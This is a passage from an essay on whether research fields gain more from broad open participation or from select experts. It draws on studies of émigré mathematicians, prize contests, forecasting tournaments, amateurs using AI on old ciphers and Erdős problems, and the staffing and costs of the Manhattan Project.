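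Younger mathematicians suffered most. Those in Soviet-style fields with less than ten years' experience became much more likely to stop publishing. But students supervised by a Soviet émigré later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students.

Funders can attract excellent people to a field without enlarging it, because when the number of posts is fixed, new arrivals mostly change who fills them. If the foundations had paid for even a few hundred more posts, American mathematics might have gained the émigrés and kept more of its younger researchers.

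### Medallists who never became mathematicians

A field can also miss out on able people who never enter it. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the careers of people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Decades later, those with higher scores tended to have more mathematical papers and citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics programmes.

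Contestants from poor countries published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received less than half as many citations. They were probably at least as able, since many would have reached that score with less coaching. Mathematics lost much of their talent, though some of those who didn't become mathematicians presumably did useful work in other occupations.

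People born in rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides their opportunities, so this comparison isn't a natural experiment like a scientist's sudden death. It does suggest that selection can be fairly accurate early in life, at least in a subject where a teenager can show exceptional ability in a two-day exam. It also gives funders who want only the best people a reason to search widely, because some people who pass a demanding test never get the chance to do research.

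### Applying this to a young field

Nearly all the people in these studies were trained professionals, and many were eminent. Even the outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died were mostly established scientists from other parts of biology and medicine. Complete beginners wrote only about 1% of the papers in the subfields. The outsiders' success is a reason to make it easy for good researchers to move between fields, but it provides very little evidence about what untested enthusiasts would contribute.

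A young field with large neighbours could benefit from the same kind of movement. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so when a subfield opened up, many people already had relevant skills. A field that needs rare knowledge would probably attract fewer useful outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to keep control where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment, because someone has to decide who may use it.

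The crowding in American mathematics depended on a nearly fixed number of jobs. Where funders create posts as good candidates appear, a new arrival doesn't have to displace anyone. But funders can't quickly produce more experienced supervisors, and a young field has few of them. Borjas and Doran describe another study, in which Waldinger found that the loss of outstanding scientists harmed doctoral students in Germany but not established colleagues. Beginners seem to depend on leading researchers in a way that established researchers don't, so a field made up mostly of beginners could lose a lot if its few experienced people left or became too busy to teach.

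A few famous people may also have wider influence in a small field. Outsiders whom a star discouraged from entering one of the 3,076 subfields could still do good work in another. In a field with only a handful of research agendas, people reluctant to challenge its founders may have nowhere else to go within it. But Azoulay and colleagues thought a founder's control might do some good at this early stage, and the deaths they studied cannot show which effect is larger.

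## Contests and projects open to anyone

Some organisations publish a technical problem, let anyone attempt it and reward whoever does best. Their records show what people contribute when nobody has chosen them in advance. Studies of established scientists who died or emigrated can't show this.

### Problems that company laboratories couldn't solve

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, thought only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found the practical solution by building a clock that was accurate enough.

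InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001, runs a modern version of such contests. It posts other companies' research problems online and pays a prize for a solution that meets stated criteria. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. The average prize was about $30,000.

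More than 80,000 people registered with InnoCentive. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The companies that posted the problems judged 49 of them solved, or about 30%. That is a good result for problems the companies had failed to solve themselves, although they may have chosen ones they thought outsiders could solve. Solved problems received 17 submissions on average, compared with seven for unsolved ones. More attempts may have raised the odds of success, but easier problems would also have attracted more attempts.

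InnoCentive did not screen participants, but universities had already selected and trained most of the people who submitted solutions. Among the 320 who completed a survey, 65% had a PhD and another 19% had some other advanced degree.

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked these people how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Those who placed it further away were more likely to win. One company had consulted specialists inside and outside the firm and still couldn't interpret tissue damage that had appeared in a research programme. A protein crystallographer, who wouldn't normally work on toxicology, solved the problem with methods common in her field. Another problem, about a food-grade polymer, had four winners who each used a different method: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering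 drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

Outsiders probably did well because the companies had already tried the usual methods, so another person with the same training had little to add. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their submissions at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. The contests therefore often served to find someone who already had much of the answer. A larger talent pool is more likely to include such a person, even if few of its members do anything original.

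But the effect of distance was small. Each extra point on the scale raised the chance of winning by about 3%, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The average rating was 2.9, so most people worked within their own field or near its edge. Those who thought they were too far away presumably never entered, and the researchers warned against assuming that more distance is always better. Women were also more likely to win than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani took as further evidence that outsiders do well, but the survey included only seven female winners.

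### Adding competitors

An extra contestant adds another chance of a better solution, but may also make the others try less, because their chance of winning falls. The best-of-N model includes only the first effect, so in that model an extra contestant can only help. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects at TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests.

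Several hundred programmers typically signed up for a session, and TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of up to twenty direct competitors. Everyone in a division had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, and a computer scored their programs. The size of a room depended partly on how many people decided not to turn up. They made that decision before seeing the problems or their rivals, so the differences in size come close to a natural experiment.

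Across 9,661 contests, each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, from a mean of about 283, but hardly changed the best score. Boudreau and colleagues then separated problems that drew on one area of programming, such as geometry, from those that combined several. Single-area problems usually had a standard solution method, while good programmers often disagreed about how to begin the combined ones. The table shows how each additional competitor changed the scores.

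| Kind of problem | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| One area of programming | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On problems that combined several areas, the extra attempts seem to have made up for the loss of effort. But the gain of 2.2 points is smaller than the standard errors of the estimates behind it, which were 2.4 and 3.1. The evidence is stronger that additional rivals did less harm on these problems than on routine ones.

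An earlier model of such contests implied that every contestant makes less effort as the contest grows. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrected mistakes in that model and showed that some of the most expert contestants may work harder, because they expect their best rival to be stronger. This effect does not appear in the TopCoder scores. With each extra competitor, the 90th percentile of scores fell by 9.4 points and the 25th percentile by only 1.7, though low scores had less room to fall.

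Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and everyone had already earned a place in TopCoder's upper division. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a few strong programmers to a group of strong programmers, so it can't show whether 10,000 enthusiasts would do better than 20 experts.

### Thirty programs better than the standard tool

In one genomics contest, outsiders competed directly with specialists' tools. The body builds each antibody gene by joining segments from three known sets, but changes at the joins and later mutations make the original segments hard to identify. Immunologists need to work out which segments went into each of 100,000 or more sequences.

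Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, rewrote this task without any biology. Contestants received 100,000 strings of letters, each made from three shorter strings and then altered, and had to write a program to identify the original three. The contest ran on TopCoder for two weeks with $6,000 in prizes and attracted 733 people, of whom 122 submitted programs. None of them was a computational biologist, and only five worked in research and development or the life sciences.

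MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health, identified 72% of the segments correctly. A program called idAb, which one of the study's authors had written for this purpose, identified 77%. Thirty contestants beat MegaBLAST, sixteen beat idAb, and eight reached 80%, close to the highest accuracy possible with that data. The gains in speed were much larger. For a million sequences, MegaBLAST took over four hours and idAb 47 minutes, while the three fastest contest programs took 16 seconds.

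The contestants reported 2,684 hours of work, so the prizes came to about $2.24 an hour. That figure leaves out the time that specialists spent restating the problem, building test data and designing a score that rewarded both accuracy and speed. It also helped that the contestants, though outsiders to immunology, knew a great deal about processing strings quickly, which was the task that remained.

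The contest would probably have produced a very good program with far fewer entrants. If a random 20 of the 122 people who submitted programs had entered, there would have been a 77% chance of getting at least one of the eight most accurate programs. A problem that only one person in 10,000 can solve would require far more entrants.

*Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three later contests in which contestants also beat established methods, including one on grouping related antibodies. The examples were chosen to show what contests can do, so we can't tell from them how often contests fail. TopCoder also had a stake in the 2013 result. Lakhani and colleagues disclosed that the company employed one of the study's authors and had paid another as a consultant.

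### From a large pool to elite teams

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, then formed an elite group from the best of them. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project's entry in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, started in 2011. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country leaving the euro by a given date.

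The project scored each forecast by its squared error. Someone who gave an 80% probability to an event that then happened scored (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. After the first year, the project put roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, about sixty people, in teams of about twelve and called them superforecasters. Their average score in that first year had been 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else.

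The superforecasters improved in the second year and stayed well ahead of the other forecasters. If they had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's results in successive years at about 0.65. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next. The project selected people accurately because it had tested them on the task itself, with many questions. The superforecasters included a retired computer programmer and a retired employee of the US Department of Agriculture. A panel looking for experts on world affairs would probably have passed over both.

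The project also assigned ordinary volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and the teams were about 23% more accurate in the first year. Superforecasters became about 50% more accurate after joining elite teams, but the project kept no equally good forecasters outside those teams for comparison. Their improvement could have come from better colleagues, practice or the motivation that the title gave them.

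The project supports letting many people enter, measuring their performance, and then concentrating on the best performers. A funder who had hired sixty eminent experts at the start would have missed most of the people the project found, and giving all the volunteers equal weight would have ignored what the first year revealed about them. But this sequence worked quickly because forecasters could answer dozens of questions in a year and soon learn whether they were right, whereas a researcher may attempt only a few hard problems in a career.

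### Who did the work in Foldit and Polymath

Contestants usually work in isolation. Foldit and Polymath let participants build on one another's work, and in both projects a small share of participants made most of the progress.

Foldit is a computer game that scientists at the University of Washington released in 2008. Players bend and twist a protein, and their score rises as the shape becomes more stable. Tens of thousands of people had played it by 2010, most of them with no training in biochemistry. In 2011 players modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to work out its structure, after more than a decade of failed attempts. Three members of one team, the Contenders, took the decisive steps, each improving the previous person's model. Players also wrote and shared small programs for folding proteins, and Lakhani and colleagues rated the best of these as equal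 to the algorithms from university laboratories.

The game let people without a scientific education discover that they were good at manipulating shapes, a skill no hiring committee would have tested. It depended on professional scientists to devise the scoring, choose the puzzles and check the results in the laboratory.

Polymath started in 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to solve a research problem together. They looked for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, it states that if a noughts and crosses board has enough dimensions, any set containing a fixed share of its cells must include a complete line. In *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), Michael Nielsen counted 27 people who posted about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days. By then they had essentially found a proof.

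Anyone could take part, and a schoolteacher was one of the first to comment. But a few professional mathematicians, including the Fields Medalists Gowers and Terence Tao, did much of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but the number settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew. People who couldn't follow the discussion dropped out without anyone having to reject them.

A later Polymath project improved a result about gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The Polymath group reduced that figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, then a new postdoctoral researcher, independently found a different method that lowered it to 600, and he joined the group, which went on to reach 246. Individuals found the new methods, and the group was very good at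 improving them. Everyone could tell at once whether a suggestion had helped, because the goal was to lower a number.

### Amateurs with AI

Since late 2025, general-purpose AI models have let enthusiasts solve problems that had been far beyond them, such as old ciphers. Amateurs were already good at breaking these ciphers before such models existed. According to HowStuffWorks' *Why Historical Cryptologists Need to Be 'Part Mozart, Part Accountant'*, three amateurs published their solution to a set of letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, in 2023. Their software assigned letters to the symbols at random and kept each change that made the text more readable. Another team solved a message from the Zodiac Killer that had gone unsolved for 51 years. Members of both teams had spent a long time learning to break codes.

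In the autumn of 2026, Carter Church, an AI engineer who had never tried to break a historical cipher, solved a letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that he gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a poor scan of about 1,300 signs. The model transcribed the signs and searched the web, where it found a partial key that the historian Daniel Tant had compiled, apparently under a slightly wrong name. The key explained 33 of the 155 different signs, and the model worked out the rest.

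The often-quoted six hours is the model's running time. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that Church spent a few evenings on the project. He chose a suitable letter and had the solution checked by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. So the AI did nearly all the codebreaking, using a historian's earlier work, while the amateurs found the problem and confirmed the answer.

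Tomokiyo told AFP that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. The list had been open to everyone for years, and its readers can't have become much more numerous or skilled within a few weeks, so better models must explain most of the change. The crowd contributed by trying the models on dozens of ciphers, which no single historian had found worth the time.

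Something similar happened with the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, 1,179 of which appear on a public website. By February 2026, AI tools had helped with about 100 of them, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). At first the tools mostly found solutions already in the literature, but at least two of the proofs were original.

The best-documented amateur result concerns problem 1196, which is about primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in such a set are large, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over every number *n* in the set can't be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford University, had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one.

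heise online's *Creative solution* reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematics degree, solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. He knew nothing of the problem's history. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price said he sometimes gave Erdős problems to the AI to see what it would produce. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge he had worked with before.

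According to Tao, everyone who had studied the problem had begun with the same standard moves, while the AI used a well-known formula that nobody had thought to apply. InnoCentive's outsiders had a similar advantage, but here the fresh approach came from the model, since Price hadn't suggested one. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor" and thought it took an expert to see what it meant, according to Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*. Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then wrote *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) to explain and extend the result.

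Price's main contribution was to try the problem. That was useful because experts had no reason to expect a single prompt to succeed, but a company can also run a model on every problem in a list. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a more important result from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. No crowd of amateurs was involved, though mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

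Nobody knows how many attempts by amateurs failed, because people rarely announce failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this by fixing their list of problems in advance. They chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones, and gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Amateurs who pick easier problems may succeed more often. But if the chance is 3% per problem, a crowd that tries 100 different problems can expect about three solutions, while a single enthusiast who tries five will probably get none.

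### Clear statements and cheap checks

In all these projects, people knew what would count as a solution, and checking an answer took far less work than finding one. A computer could run the TopCoder programs, and the forecasts could be compared with what happened. A wrong key to a cipher almost never produces a sensible letter in French, so Church could trust a result he had no training to derive himself. When checking is this easy, an organiser can ignore thousands of bad attempts, so the problem is a strong-link one in practice.

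Writing a clear statement of the problem usually takes an expert. Jeppesen and Lakhani regarded such a statement as a precondition for sending a problem to outsiders. In the genomics contest, specialists removed the biology from the problem and decided how to balance speed against accuracy before any contestant saw the task. Experts can't prepare a problem this way if they don't yet agree on what it is. A crowd might suggest new ways to see it, but somebody would still have to judge the suggestions.

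Contestants can also score well for the wrong reasons. Lakhani and colleagues warned that contestants will find accidental patterns in test data and probably exploit them, so the organisers kept a separate dataset secret for the final scoring. With more contestants, more people look for such shortcuts, which supports the worry about proxies in the dispute over alignment.

A large crowd is a disadvantage when checking is slow. If 10,000 people each send in a proposal and an expert needs a day to judge one, judging them all would take one expert about forty working years. If the organisers can spare one expert for one year, they can read only 250 proposals and must choose those by some quick signal, such as the sender's qualifications. They are then selecting people in advance again, with all the errors that involves. AI makes this harder, because an enthusiast can now use it to produce in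 minutes a plausible proof that a specialist needs days to understand.

Mathematicians can partly solve this problem by writing proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only solutions in that form. Researchers in fields without such a tool can sometimes separate out a part of the problem that has a clear test and open it to everyone. The rest suits a smaller group whose members know one another's work well enough to judge it.

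The Good Judgment Project's sequence also depends on measurable early results. A funder could give newcomers trial problems with known answers and hire those who do best, but this works only if skill at the trial problems carries over to the real problem. Research bounties for AI safety also have this measurement problem when judges can't agree on which entries represent progress.

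## The Manhattan Project

The American government, with British help, built the atomic bomb through a project that was nearly the opposite of an open contest. Officials kept the problem secret, picked the leading scientists and told most of the workforce nothing about what they were making. The bomb designs came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer led a remarkable group of physicists, but most of the project's people and money were elsewhere. People who favour elite groups often cite the project's success, and they tend to have Los Alamos in mind.

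### Where the people and money went

Historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) cites a once-secret staffing report that lists 125,310 employees at the project's peak in June 1944. A couple of thousand at most worked at Los Alamos and its related sites.

People left constantly, so the project hired far more than that. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, turnover among construction crews averaged 20% a month. Wellerstein assumed 17% a month for the whole project and estimated that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Hiring continued after the war, which probably explains why the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000.

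Wellerstein prefers the cumulative number of workers as a measure of how many people it took to make the bomb. The peak workforce is more useful for a question about staffing, because the cumulative figure also counts people who replaced workers who had left. Even the peak was about fifty times the 2,500 people who worked at Los Alamos at the end of the war.

The spending was just as uneven. The table shows costs to the end of 1945, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

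| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

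In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) concludes from these figures that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, testifying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

A share of the budget doesn't measure how hard a contribution was to replace, though. The project resembled Kremer's O-ring model, in which a failure at any step ruins the product. Uranium from Oak Ridge and a working bomb design would each have been useless without the other. Determining whose work was decisive requires examining the project stage by stage.

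### Two refugees and a report in a safe

By 1939 physicists knew that a uranium nucleus releases energy and neutrons when it splits, and that those neutrons might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. They didn't know whether anyone could use this to make a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful form. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which hinders the reaction. The two are chemically identical, so separating them is very hard. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, thought a bomb was unlikely.

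The American government moved cautiously. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes how President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000.

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need considerably less uranium-235 than other physicists had assumed. They had time for the question partly because British officials kept recent arrivals from enemy countries out of secret radar work. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they also warned in their memorandum that Germany might already be developing such a weapon. They gave it to the physicist Mark Oliphant, who sent it on to London, where the MAUD Committee,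 a group of leading physicists, took it up.

The estimate was too low. Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project* that German scientists made more accurate estimates. The mistake may well have helped, since it made the bomb look easier to build than it was. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

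American experts had reached a much vaguer conclusion. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the subject. Its chairman, Arthur Compton, and one of its members, Ernest Lawrence, were Nobel laureates. The committee considered a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons, though a slow reaction would probably blow the metal apart before much of it had split. It didn't expect a bomb before 1945. Compton's brother Karl, also a physicist, had already complained that the British were ahead, even though he thought them inferior in numbers and ability. The British were ahead probably because Frisch and Peierls had asked the better question of what fast neutrons would do in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235.

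In late August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded to the British findings. According to Oliphant, Briggs had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the committee to work on nothing but the bomb. He also made his case to Lawrence and to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime research.

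Other documents make Briggs look less obstructive and Oliphant less decisive. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* states that Bush had received a draft in July, before Oliphant's visit. In May, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had recommended an intensified effort over the next six months and mentioned that Briggs wanted the same.

In either version, very few people were involved. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October and had Compton's committee review the question again and estimate the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosive chain reaction. The committee put it between 2 and 100 kilograms. Roosevelt approved the work, apparently without consulting anyone except Bush. Wellerstein thinks that if more people had taken part in the decision, they could easily have delayed or stopped the project.

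This stage supports the case for elites better than any other part of the project. Two people, Frisch and Peierls, did the key calculation, and perhaps a dozen turned it into policy. But Frisch and Peierls chose the problem themselves, as enthusiasts do, although they were far better qualified than most enthusiasts.

### Paying for several routes at once

By 1942 scientists had four main ways to make fuel for a bomb and no reliable way to choose between them.

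- **Gaseous diffusion** meant pumping uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules pass through slightly faster, so after a great many repetitions the gas contains much more uranium-235.
- **Electromagnetic separation** used magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms bend more and land in a separate collector.
- **The centrifuge** spun the gas so that the lighter molecules gathered near the centre.
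- **A reactor** exposed uranium-238 to neutrons, which turned some of it into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists could extract it.

All of these looked daunting. In 1940 one electromagnetic machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders couldn't identify a front-runner, so they recommended pursuing all four. By November they had dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and had decided to take the other three towards full-scale production before finishing the research. Gosling writes that building plants without first testing smaller ones went against all normal manufacturing practice, and the operators spent a lot of time fixing faults.

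The MAUD Committee had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, plutonium and thermal diffusion. Three of the four dismissed methods were later used to make material for the bombs. For the Hiroshima bomb, a thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and electromagnetic separation raised it to an average of 84%. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The committee was right that a bomb was possible but wrong about most of the ways to make one, and a project that relied only on gaseous diffusion would probably not have produced a bomb before the war ended.

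Trying several methods makes sense in a strong-link problem, where only one has to succeed. But in the Manhattan Project, trying each method meant building a factory. The gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants alone took 52% of the budget, and more volunteers with good ideas could not have replaced that money. The whole project cost about five times the $400 million that Bush had estimated in 1942.

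The project also needed someone who could get scarce materials in wartime. Its first army head, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying the Tennessee site while he studied it further. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, took over. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and secured a higher priority for supplies. Wellerstein considers it plausible that Groves was the most indispensable person on the project.

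Groves depended on large companies and their workers. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, ran the electromagnetic one. Oak Ridge employed more than 45,000 construction workers at its peak and needed about as many people to run the plants. The women who operated the electromagnetic machines watched dials and adjusted knobs without knowing they were separating uranium.

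Most of the workforce hadn't chosen the problem and didn't know what it was, so the project's size is poor evidence that recruiting thousands of enthusiasts works. The project shows that a few people can set a problem that takes a lot of labour to solve.

### DuPont's spare tubes

Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942 at a power of half a watt. The Hanford reactors were meant to run at 250 million watts. Groves wanted DuPont, a large chemical company, to build and operate them, which disappointed the Chicago scientists who had developed the idea. DuPont's managers were reluctant. They thought industry could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 only in the best circumstances, and that the chances were low.

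The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944 and soon began to shut itself down. As it ran, it produced xenon-135, which absorbed so many neutrons that too few remained to keep the chain reaction going. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, a DuPont chemist recalled how unexpected this was. The highest known value for an atom's tendency to capture neutrons had been about 50,000 barns, and the value for xenon-135 turned out to be about 3.5 million.

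John Wheeler, a physicist on DuPont's team, had worried about such a problem in advance. He had calculated that the reactor could cope with a by-product of up to about 150,000 barns, enough for any then known. When the reactor failed, he soon worked out that xenon was the likely cause.

The operators could fix the problem because DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004 fuel tubes instead of the 1,500 in the original design. Some scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. With the additional tubes loaded, the reactor produced enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Hanford discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February.

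People who worked on the reactor disagree about who deserves credit for its extra tubes. One letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits Hood Worthington of DuPont with adding a one-third margin, as chemical engineers normally did. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had helped with the original design, replied under the same title that uranium had been so scarce in 1942 that the designers had to make do with 200 tons, which limited them to 1,500 tubes (Weinberg, 2004). A witness had told him that Fermi first suggested the larger number, and Wheeler had told him that another DuPont engineer, George Graves, made the decision.

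Several people were probably responsible for the margin, since Babcock recalled going with Graves to persuade DuPont's manufacturing director to accept it. In every account, however, the reactor needed engineers willing to pay for capacity that might never be used and physicists who could quickly diagnose an unfamiliar fault. DuPont had both, because Wheeler, who had developed a theory of fission with the physicist Niels Bohr, worked alongside its engineers.

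### The turn to implosion

The simplest design for a bomb was a gun that fired one piece of fuel into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. In the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that this wouldn't work with plutonium from a reactor. The plutonium contained an impurity, plutonium-240, that gave off stray neutrons, which would start the reaction too early. The pieces would melt before they came together properly. Unless Los Alamos found another design, everything the government had spent at Hanford would be wasted.

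The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. The pressure has to be almost perfectly even, so all the explosives have to go off at nearly the same instant. Few people took the idea seriously when Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, began working on it in the spring of 1943. Oppenheimer let him run a small, low-priority programme anyway, so Los Alamos had more than a year's work to build on when the gun design failed.

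Seidel, in *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, describes how many specialists the method needed:

- John von Neumann, a mathematician who visited as a consultant, pointed out that implosion would need less plutonium than a gun.
- George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard explosives expert, took charge of the explosives.
- James Tuck, from the British team, had studied how to combine explosives so that they focus a blast, much as a lens focuses light.
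- Norris Bradbury, a physicist serving in the navy, worked on casting the explosives in the right shapes.
- Luis Alvarez and a student devised a way to set them all off together.

Kistiakowsky was still so doubtful in the spring of 1944 that he wrote a mock forecast of the coming year. The forecast ended with a failed test, frantic work and the line "Kistiakowsky goes nuts and is locked up".

On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave up on a gun-type plutonium bomb. According to the Department of Energy, Oppenheimer then reorganised the laboratory around implosion, creating one division for the device and another for its explosives. The staff grew from about 1,100 to more than 2,500 within a year. On 16 July 1945 the first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

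Brooks's law predicts that doubling the staff of a late project makes it later. Los Alamos may have avoided this because much of the work divided into parts that needed different skills, so a newcomer who knew how to cast explosives didn't first have to learn nuclear physics. Wellerstein notes that the laboratory had roughly equal numbers of physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Nobody can say whether a smaller group would have finished sooner, but a group of only the best theoretical physicists would have lacked most of the skills that implosion required.

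### Why Germany didn't build a bomb

Germany began with obvious advantages. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, stayed in the country and worked on uranium during the war. Yet the Germans never built a bomb or even a working reactor.

Wellerstein emphasises a decision in early 1942, when the German army reviewed the research and asked whether a major effort would help to win the war. The army considered a bomb technically feasible, but expensive, risky and slow to build. German leaders expected to win soon, so they supported only a small reactor programme. Gosling partly attributes the failure to the government's inability to agree on a coherent strategy.

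A second explanation is that Heisenberg and his colleagues misunderstood the physics. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the German project, blamed their mistakes and Nazi interference in science. After the war in Europe, the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, including Heisenberg. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first suggested that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He worked out a much better figure within days, which suggests that he was capable of the calculation but hadn't studied it carefully before. The German army's report of February 1942 had also given a reasonable range, 10 to 100 kilograms.

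The journalist Thomas Powers argued for a third explanation, that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back on moral grounds. Most historians are unconvinced. Much of the evidence comes from what German scientists said after the war, when they had good reason to claim moral motives.

Another explanation for Germany's failure is that the Nazi government had driven out many of the country's best physicists in the dismissals that Waldinger studied. A further explanation is that a faulty measurement in 1941 led the Germans to conclude that graphite would not work in a reactor. They used heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. The Americans chose graphite but also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed. Germany had a much smaller budget, so a single mistaken measurement could do far more damage to its project.

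The mistakes help explain why Germany had no reactor, but they matter less in explaining why it had no bomb, because even with perfect physics the Germans would have lacked the factories to make fuel. This is why Wellerstein thinks it hardly matters whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. But the explanations overlap, because the army might have decided differently if German physicists had been more confident and had pressed their case as Oliphant did.

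Germany's failure can't be explained simply by its reliance on an elite few. Until 1941 the American programme was also small, with some very eminent physicists, and Wellerstein thinks it could easily have ended the same way without the British. We can learn from Germany's failure that a few outstanding scientists aren't enough when a project needs factories, but we can learn little about how many scientists such a project should have.

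### The Soviet project and its stolen design

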